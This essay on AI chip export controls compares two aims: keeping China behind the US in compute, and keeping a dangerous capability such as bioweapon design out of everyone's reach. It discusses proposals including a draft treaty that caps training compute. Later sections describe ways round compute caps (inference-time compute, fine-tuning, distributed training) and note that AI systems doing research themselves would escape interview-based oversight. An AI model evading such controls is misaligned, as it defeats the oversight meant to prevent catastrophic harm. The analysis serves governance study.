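# Two goals for controlling AI chips: keeping a rival behind, or keeping a dangerous capability out of reach

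## Chips, computing power and the two goals

Export controls on AI chips are government limits on who may buy the specialised processors that modern artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. A government may use such controls to keep a rival country behind the leading AI developers, or to keep a particular dangerous capability, such as the design of a biological weapon, out of reach. Within a few years, the same controls can achieve one aim but not the other, because AI developers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they already have. People tend to discuss the two aims as if they were one because both start with blocking chip sales.

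### Training a model and running it

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. Analysts use Nvidia's H100, which sold for about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, as a common unit for comparing chips. People in the field call the computing power used to train or run AI models "compute", and they count it in arithmetic operations or in chips.

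A large language model is a file of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developers' software feeds the model vast amounts of text, compares its predictions with the words that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made those predictions better. In October 2023, a US executive order required companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No publicly known model had reached that size when Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. With 30,000 chips it would take about 39 days, and in practice longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting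 for results from one another.

The frontier, meaning the most capable models and their developers, has moved past that point. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells).

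Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computing power than training it. The weights no longer change, and the main requirement is enough memory to hold them. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. Barnett also says the top downloadable models are about one terabyte, which fits in the memory of thirteen H100s. Serving the public takes many more chips, because a popular chatbot needs thousands of copies running at once. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload.

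A shortage of chips hinders a country that wants to train a new frontier model or offer one to a hundred million people, but it does very little to stop a small group that has obtained a finished model from running one copy.

### Why chips, and what a licence does

Compute is one of three technical ingredients of an AI model. The other two, data and algorithms (the methods and code that turn data into a model), are information. Once somebody has published a training method, anyone can copy it for free. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

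A chip is an object. While one company is using it nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Officials can count chips and rank them by measurable specifications such as operations per second. Large clusters are also hard to hide: the biggest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt of power, which Epoch AI compares to the needs of a million American homes. (A determined state could still put one underground, as Sastry and colleagues concede.)

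Few firms can make AI chips. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own, but nearly all of them have the chips made by TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and fast memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A government with influence over any of these companies can affect an entire country's supply of chips.

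Governments usually control AI chips through export licences, which permit particular sales abroad. US rules define the controlled chips by performance thresholds, and a chip above the threshold needs a licence for restricted destinations. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, which approves the sale, attaches conditions or refuses it. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that implement it. A licence requirement can also apply after the first sale. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US order that covered export, re-export to a third country and transfer within a country, although it applied to AI models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, rather than chips.

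*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that governance based on compute persists because it fits the tools export officials already had, which were written thresholds and shipment licences. The warning is fair, because a rule about chips can be workable, since chips are easy to count, without settling whether fewer chips will prevent whatever the government is worried about.

A licence covers the sale of chips, but officials see little of what happens to them afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls assume someone can check how the buyer uses the chips, notice when a middleman diverts them through a third country, and stop a restricted customer from renting equivalent computing power over the internet. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents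 into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

### Stock and flow

Suppose a country has 10,000 AI chips installed and buys another 5,000 each year. The 10,000 are its stock and the 5,000 are its flow. After a year of normal trade it has 15,000. If its supplier's government refuses all export licences, and the country has no other source, the flow drops to zero but the stock stays at 10,000, because refusing licences doesn't remove chips that are already installed.

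Chips reach China through licensed sales, smuggling and Chinese factories. Chinese production is still small by world standards. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that customs records suggest about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

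New chips matter so much because the total computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. If that pace holds for several years, some 60 percent of all the computing power ever delivered will have arrived in the previous twelve months, so a country that misses one year of deliveries misses more than was delivered in all earlier years combined.

Old chips keep working after newer ones come out. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Developers then move to newer chips because those deliver more computation per dollar and per watt, but a country that can't buy them has good reason to keep using its old ones.

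Export controls are better suited to limiting the flow of new chips than to controlling the stock already sold, which would be much harder for a government to go after. New chips come out of a handful of factories, while the ones already sold sit in data centers in many countries, and some have no paper trail. Barnett judges that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already distributed.

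### Two goals and one country

Algorithmic progress also separates the two goals. It is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute a developer needs for a given capability, so the same chips, running for the same number of weeks, can produce a better model this year than last year. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from threefold to sixtyfold.

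A *frontier-relative goal* is the aim of keeping a named rival behind the frontier by some margin, measured in chips, months or model quality, regardless of either side's absolute level. A *fixed-capability goal* is the aim of keeping some or all actors from reaching one specified dangerous capability, either permanently or until a certain date.

Suppose the country with 10,000 chips is cut off completely, while a leading country starts with 100,000 chips of the same kind and its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with the world trend. Suppose also that methods improve threefold a year, the slow end of the range, and that both countries can use the improvements.

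| Years after the cut-off | Leader's chips | Leader's chips for each chip the other country has | What the 10,000 chips can do, in chips using year-0 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 25 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 625,000 | 62.5 | 90,000 |
| 3 | 1,562,500 | 156 | 270,000 |

The leader's advantage in chips grows from 10:1 to more than 150:1 in three years. An official with a frontier-relative goal, which is to keep a rival behind, would welcome this. Better methods do not close the gap, because the leader also uses them, and on far more chips.

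An official who wants to keep a fixed capability out of reach would look at the last column. Each year the embargoed country can train models it could not train the year before, even without new chips. If a model able to help design a biological weapon takes all of the leader's 100,000 chips to train at the cut-off, the embargoed country can train it too shortly after the second anniversary, even though it is then further behind the leader than ever.

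The figures are illustrative, and their most doubtful assumption is that both countries have the same methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that leading developers have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. If the leader's methods stay secret, the last column grows more slowly, but it would stop growing only if researchers in the embargoed country learned nothing from abroad and invented nothing themselves.

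The choice of goal changes what a government should do next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers a world in which strong export controls and very strong security around American models preserve the US lead. Washington could then govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, without an agreement with Beijing, "at least in the short term". That qualification matters because a lead delays a rival from reaching a given capability but does not prevent it. The paper's alternative is an international agreement that limits large training runs for all countries, including the United States, and is verified by inspectors or tamper-resistant hardware. This is a fixed-capability policy, and it requires far more of a government than refusing export licences does.

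The two goals raise three questions. For which of them is withholding chips a suitable means? Which can a government meet despite smuggling, a rival's own factories and the chips already installed? And which has the US government been pursuing since October 2022?

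## Keeping a rival behind the frontier

To keep a rival behind, policymakers must decide who should stay ahead of whom, on what measure, and by how much. For the United States, the rival is China, but that could mean counting only the chips inside China or all the chips Chinese companies use, including those they rent abroad. The measure could be the speed of a single chip, a country's total compute, or the ability of its best models.

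A government can set the gap as a ratio, so that the leader always has at least *k* times as much compute as the rival, or as a lag, so that the rival has no more today than the leader had *L* years ago. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* every year, a lag of *L* years equals a ratio of *g* to the power *L*. At growth of 2.5-fold a year, a lag of 18 months equals a ratio of about 4 to 1, and a ratio of 10 to 1 equals a lag of about two and a half years. In 2023 additions of computing capacity grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a ratio of 10 to 1 equals a lag of only about 15 months. If an official holds the ratio steady, the lag therefore shrinks when chipmaking speeds up and grows when it slows. The lag between American and Chinese models is shorter than these lags in computing power, at six to nine months by Dan Wang's estimate in Freedom Frequency's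 *America and China*.

US officials and politicians have pursued or proposed four versions of the goal: the largest possible lead, a lag of one or two chip generations, a limit tied to the rival's own best chip, and a fixed ratio of total compute.

### As far ahead as possible

In 2022 the Biden administration set out to keep "as large of a lead as possible", in the words of its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), officials set a fixed limit on chip performance, lowered it over time, and kept tightening restrictions on the equipment China needs to make its own chips.

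The aim of keeping a rival behind sets no limit on which chips to restrict. Any chip that adds to China's total computing power shrinks the lead, so an official who takes the aim literally would refuse to export a weak chip as readily as a strong one. Only some other concern, such as Nvidia's revenue, would give that official a reason to stop.

The aim of keeping a rival behind also doesn't specify when the lead should be measured. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia chips have to run more of their work on Huawei's, and Epoch AI describes how this could help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, so that later developers get more out of the same chips. A total ban might therefore produce a larger lead in 2027 and a smaller one in 2032. For this decade, though, the evidence mostly favours refusing to sell, if the size of the lead is all that matters. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips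 to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that exports would add to China's supply of compute and do little to slow its efforts to make chips at home.

### A generation or two behind

The second Trump administration reportedly planned to sell China chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art". Its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had earlier defended sales of Nvidia's H20 chip on the grounds that it was only the company's fourth best.

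The H200 shows the problem with a lag rule. It is old by American standards, because Nvidia has since released a faster generation, Blackwell. But according to the Institute for Progress comparison that AI Frontiers uses, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of memory). If Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia, a rule that permits chips 18 months old gives Chinese buyers something 18 to 30 months ahead of what they could get at home. The benefit to them also grows over time. Nvidia's advantage per chip is about sevenfold on paper in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it will reach roughly 17.5-fold in 2027. A lag rule raises the limit on exports as fast as Nvidia's chips improve.

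A limit on chip quality also doesn't limit how many chips a rival can use. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's nearest equivalent links 72 Blackwells. Each Huawei chip has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, but the system has more than five times as many chips and, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to Lutnick about the H200, answered that the decisive factor is a country's total compute, not the performance of a single system. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks Huawei has caught up, but it is also an objection to judging exports one chip at a time.

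Developers can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but larger systems use more power, break down more often, and leave chips idle for longer while data moves between them. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. H200s would spare Chinese developers much of this trouble, because they run Nvidia's mature software, and many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use them.

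Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, importing three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimates that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because nobody knows how many H200s China would buy, or how widely developers will adopt a low-precision number format that favours Blackwell chips.

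### No better than the rival's own

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected to measuring exports against American chips at all. His letter to Lutnick, published in August 2025, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would track the chips China can make in volume and allow exports only slightly better than those (House Select Committee on China, 2025). Moolenaar later put the idea into a bill, H.R. 8306. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China* reports that the bill would permit exports up to 110 percent of the performance an adversary has demonstrated at scale. AI Frontiers favours a similar limit that would ignore prototypes, so that Chinese companies could not raise it with a showpiece chip. The H200 has 132 percent of the 910C's performance, so it would exceed a 110 percent limit based on that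 chip.

It is hard to say which chip counts as China's own. A teardown found that Huawei's 910C contained processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies. Huawei depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, and it shrank the dies, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI's figures put the 950 at about half the speed of an H100 and the older 910C at about 76 percent. The 110 percent rule would therefore allow exports at 84 percent of an H100's speed if officials used the 910C as the benchmark, and at 55 percent if they used the 950.

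The peg also fails without a limit on the number of chips. Huawei's near-term output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese suppliers can provide enough of it for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026. The rest use foreign memory from stockpiles or smugglers, or a slower substitute. Unlimited American chips of equal speed would relieve this shortage. Moolenaar's letter dealt with the problem by proposing to cap China's total AI compute at 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*.

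Two imaginary orders show how far the four versions diverge.

| Version of the goal | 2 million H200s | 2 million chips as fast as Huawei's 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible lead | Refuse | Refuse |
| 18 months behind the best US chip | Allow | Allow |
| Up to 110 percent of the 910C | Refuse | Allow |
| 10 to 1 in total compute | Allow only while the ratio holds | Allow only while the ratio holds |

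### A fixed ratio

Total compute is the number of chips weighted by their speed, so a ratio of totals limits both quality and quantity. In April 2026, AI Frontiers put the ratio of US to Chinese compute between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and proposed aiming slightly lower, at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. That would allow substantial exports and keep some Chinese developers on American hardware without greatly increasing China's capacity. AI Frontiers called a January 2026 rule too generous because it lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do. Moolenaar's 10 to 1 proposal is stricter. It would let officials approve sales only while American data centers held at least ten times China's AI compute.

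A ratio doesn't cap the rival's total. If the American total grows 2.5-fold a year for three years, a 10 to 1 rule lets the Chinese total grow more than fifteenfold too. Cutting exports also can't always maintain the ratio. If smuggling and Huawei's factories still push it down once exports are at zero, the United States can restore it only by building more chips of its own.

Both proposals need a figure for China's total, and nobody has a reliable one. Analysts have to estimate the chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling, and how long each kind of chip lasts. In 2025 the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000, and Epoch AI later reached the same figure. If the 600,000 chips separating these estimates were all 910Cs, they would be equivalent to about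 456,000 H100s. To maintain a 10-to-1 lead, American companies would then need another 4.6 million H100-equivalents.

Smuggling alone can determine whether Moolenaar's rule allows chip sales to China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, or about 3 percent of the world's stock. On that estimate, China held roughly 9 percent of the world total with smuggled chips and 6 percent without them, while the United States held about 75 percent. If officials count only legal and Chinese-made chips, the US-to-China ratio is about 12 to 1 and they can approve sales. Including smuggled chips lowers it to about 8 to 1, and they have to refuse. At the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the ratio is below 6 to 1.

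Moolenaar suggested that US intelligence agencies produce the estimate once a year. AI Frontiers doubts that they are suited to this kind of commercial research, and points out that one wrong estimate would decide a full year of orders for chips that last much longer. DeepSeek's 2025 models probably relied in part on chips that reached China before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. Since the estimate will be wrong, officials have to choose which error they prefer. They should set the ratio higher than they need if they most fear Chinese progress, or lower if they most fear lost sales.

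### How large the lead is now

America has between 7 and 12 times as much total compute as China, according to published estimates. The national shares Epoch AI derives from customs records imply a ratio of about 7 to 1, and Wang gives roughly the same figure. The American share is rising, from an average of 72 percent since 2022 to 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because so many of its chips are weak.

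The gap in production is far wider than the gap in installed chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 25 times as much computing power. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

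Satellite images give a partial check on these figures. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, then calculated how much heat the units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales record to infer which chips were probably there. They estimated the campus's computing capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 14 times as much.

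The campus is growing, but more slowly than its competitors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, Horinger will fall from 7 percent of the largest data center's capacity to about 2 percent by early 2028.

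However, comparing single sites cannot establish the national ratio, and a study of Huawei's data centers misses the Nvidia chips elsewhere in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that their data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The computers now running at Horinger draw an estimated 170 megawatts, about a ninth of that.

### Why the controls have to continue

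The American lead consists mostly of recently bought chips. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so the last two years of shipments make up about 84 percent of all the computing power sold so far. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also puts their share at "a large majority".

A lead built on recent purchases can disappear as quickly as it appeared. Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the rival has 1. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold over the next year, it gains 15 units and ends with 25. If the rival gains a tenth as much as the leader, the ratio stays at 10 to 1. If the rival gains half as much, it ends the year with 8.5 units, and the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

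The lead would last longer if total compute grew more slowly. With growth of 1.5-fold a year, the same half-sized deliveries would leave the ratio at a little over 4 to 1. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations.

When factories are at full capacity, exporting chips also reduces the supply for other customers. The Institute for Progress argues that the United States currently loses more computing power from each H200 sold to China than China gains, because the same production capacity could have made Nvidia's newer, faster chips. It estimates that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China, probably leaving fewer chips for American customers.

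Refusing licences suits this goal as long as the refusals continue. The old chips in China matter less to the ratio every year because both totals are growing so fast. But a government that relaxes its policy for a year or two can lose most of what it gained in the previous five.

### What a lead is for

According to AI Frontiers, more compute supports more research at home, more customers for American AI products, and more US government influence over how people develop and use AI. These benefits depend on different quantities, so a country can be far ahead for one purpose and only slightly ahead for another.

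Research depends on how much compute a developer can bring together for one training run and how many experiments it can run alongside. The size of the largest sites therefore matters as well as the national total. Software matters too, because a chip's speed on paper doesn't help if the run fails, as DeepSeek's did on Ascend chips.

Running models for customers depends more on memory. Each time a model produces a word, the chip has to read the model's weights again, so a fast processor sits idle if its memory is slow. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts usually convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak operations per second by the H100's. This leaves out memory, so it is a poor guide to how well a chip runs models. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, but in memory bandwidth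 it would be 3.2 percent, by Epoch AI's estimate. Huawei also competes on price in bandwidth, since its 950DT may offer about as much per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

Other evidence suggests that peak speed can understate the advantage of having the newest hardware. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A side with 10 times as many H100-equivalents as its rival could therefore run more or fewer than 10 times as many agents, depending on which chips each side has and what it runs on them.

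Military planners may care less about ratios. AI Frontiers warns that large quantities of second-rate chips could power weapons systems and intelligence analysis. An army that needs 50,000 chips to analyse its satellite images can do so once it has them, whether the other side has half a million or five million. A larger American total might still allow better defences or faster analysis.

Seeking the largest possible lead conflicts with keeping bargaining power, because a supplier can threaten to stop deliveries only while it is making some. In his letter, Moolenaar accordingly sought to keep China dependent on American hardware as well as behind. If China bought 2 million H200s in the year that Huawei made 880,000 H100-equivalents, around 70 percent of that new supply would be American, and Washington could threaten to cut it off. A complete ban would remove that option. The threat would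 cover only future deliveries, because the chips already sold would keep working, and it would weaken as Chinese memory makers expanded.

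## Keeping everyone below a dangerous capability

A government that wants to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to say what the capability is, who must not have it, and for how long. One example is a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the aim is to keep such a model from terrorist groups for five years, the leading companies can keep building stronger models, as long as they guard them well. Keeping it from a hostile state is harder, because a state can buy chips, train its own model or steal someone else's. If nobody may have it, the leading companies have to stop building such models too.

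How long a limit lasts depends on whom it is meant to stop. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that models gain once they perform well enough. As chips and methods improve, the biggest spenders reach it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. A limit that keeps individuals away from Capability X for ten years might hold back a state for only one or two.

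Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the most demanding version of this goal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty would stop everyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty has no end date. Countries would lift the restrictions once researchers knew how to make such a system safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the restrictions.

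The treaty proposal covers everyone on the expectation that a narrower ban would fail quickly. It estimates that if only American developers stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would also give up America's lead in AI, so the United States could not join it and also try to keep a rival behind.

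### Turning a capability into a compute limit

Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they can't see what a future model will be able to do, so a government that relies on chip controls has to express the dangerous capability as an amount of compute. Officials name the capability, estimate how much compute it takes to train a model that has it, set a cap some way below the estimate, and control every cluster of chips that could exceed the cap in a reasonable time.

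Suppose a dangerous capability requires an estimated 10²⁵ operations and officials set the cap at 10²⁴. Better methods shrink that tenfold margin by reducing the compute required. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the margin lasts about two years. If it falls sixtyfold a year, the top of the range in Barnett's *The Closing Window*, the margin lasts about seven months.

Officials can name only the dangers they have thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for a worldwide cap, favors counting operations over testing models, partly because tests for particular dangerous abilities miss failures nobody foresaw. A cap on operations covers unforeseen dangers, but officials can't tell whether it is too loose or needlessly tight unless they tie it to a particular capability.

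The estimate is the least reliable part. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, such as its accuracy in predicting the next word, from the capabilities that result from it. Performance improves steadily with compute, while a capability such as adding three-digit numbers can appear suddenly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tries to work out what scores a developer can reliably get from a given training budget. On some tasks, scores soon reach a stable ceiling that depends on the model's size. In mathematics the ceiling has kept changing, so an estimate made for one year's models would be wrong for the next year's.

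Officials will also feel pressure to move the cap in both directions. Better methods give them a reason to lower it, and having more models to check gives them a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers.

Some dangerous models may need so little compute that no cap would stop people from training them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a single chip could do that in a little over a day. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons. They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, though, and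 a compute cap could plausibly work only for those.

Developers can also reach a dangerous capability while staying under a training cap by using more compute when they run the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations. A model trained with 10²⁴ might match it by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and choosing among them. The paper also lists other ways around a cap, such as fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on a narrow task) or reusing parts of existing ones. The EU's threshold counts only training operations, as did the US reporting threshold that the Trump administration revoked. Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous uses of a model need a lot of compute, they may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

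### The fullest design

Draft treaties for a worldwide limit go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues describe in far more detail how a limit would work. Their rules for training are as follows.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
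| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The main cap is well below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by then. Owners could keep running those models, since many are open-weight and anyone can download them. The 10²³ rule only limits how far people can improve them. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

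Any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to evade the rule through distributed training, which here means linking many small clusters over the internet.

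Enforcing a cap on capability means finding chips that companies bought years ago, because a hidden cluster that can train a forbidden model is dangerous however small its share of the world total, and better methods make it more dangerous with time. Old chips gradually stop mattering if a government only wants to stay ahead of a rival. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s from their size, heat and power supply. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find every covered cluster, but the timetable in an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which is more plausible.

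Tracking new chips is simpler. Inspectors would follow them from the memory and processor factories to the data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The design uses export controls only against countries outside the treaty, to which members would normally refuse to sell chips.

Inspectors would then have to check that the chips are running old models and not training new ones. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Chips that are training a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions in text sends out very little. A group of 128 chips with fast connections inside it and very slow ones to everything else can therefore run a model but can't usefully join a large training run. Where inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the owners would have to switch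 them off.

The United States and China would each run their own checks and sit on a council that could order inspections at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. The council decides by consensus, so as drafted, either government could veto an inspection of its own sites. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower a cap immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it. The treaty would also allow a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project to impose sanctions, sabotage the data center with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb it.

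### Why a cap leads to limits on research

Suppose researchers keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. To keep that capability out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and about 0.6 of a chip after three. Before long they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

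A cap might slow research by itself if researchers needed large clusters for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then estimating from the original papers how much compute the inventors had used. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took a negligible number of operations, in many cases because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be shown to work without training a new model.

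The study counts only published experiments, so it misses the failures that came before them and much of the later testing at full scale. It also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because of these gaps, it understates how much compute innovation took. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. The compute used for a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continues, a tight cap could hinder more research by 2028. For now, a cap would slow progress somewhat but not stop it. Barnett draws the same conclusion about US export controls, arguing that rival countries already have enough chips to keep improving their methods.

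Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on distributed training, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. The nearest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private company.

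To enforce the limits, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Officials could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed. The limits would work best against large companies that publish, recruit and raise money in public. They would be much less effective if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, because interviews and employment checks would not work on copies of a model.

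### After someone has trained the model

All of this has to happen before anyone trains the dangerous model, because the few chips needed to run it would fit in a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored. Such a cluster could have up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run the best downloadable models. The drafters allowed this because they judged in 2025 that existing models were not dangerous enough to need such control. By August 2026, Barnett was warning that catastrophically dangerous models could come soon. The term, as Barnett uses it, includes models that could greatly speed up AI research and models that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm.

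Deleting a dangerous model would not restore the situation that existed before it was trained. Developers spread copies of the weights across many chips during training and save more copies along the way. Even a developer that erased them all could not prove it to a foreign government. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

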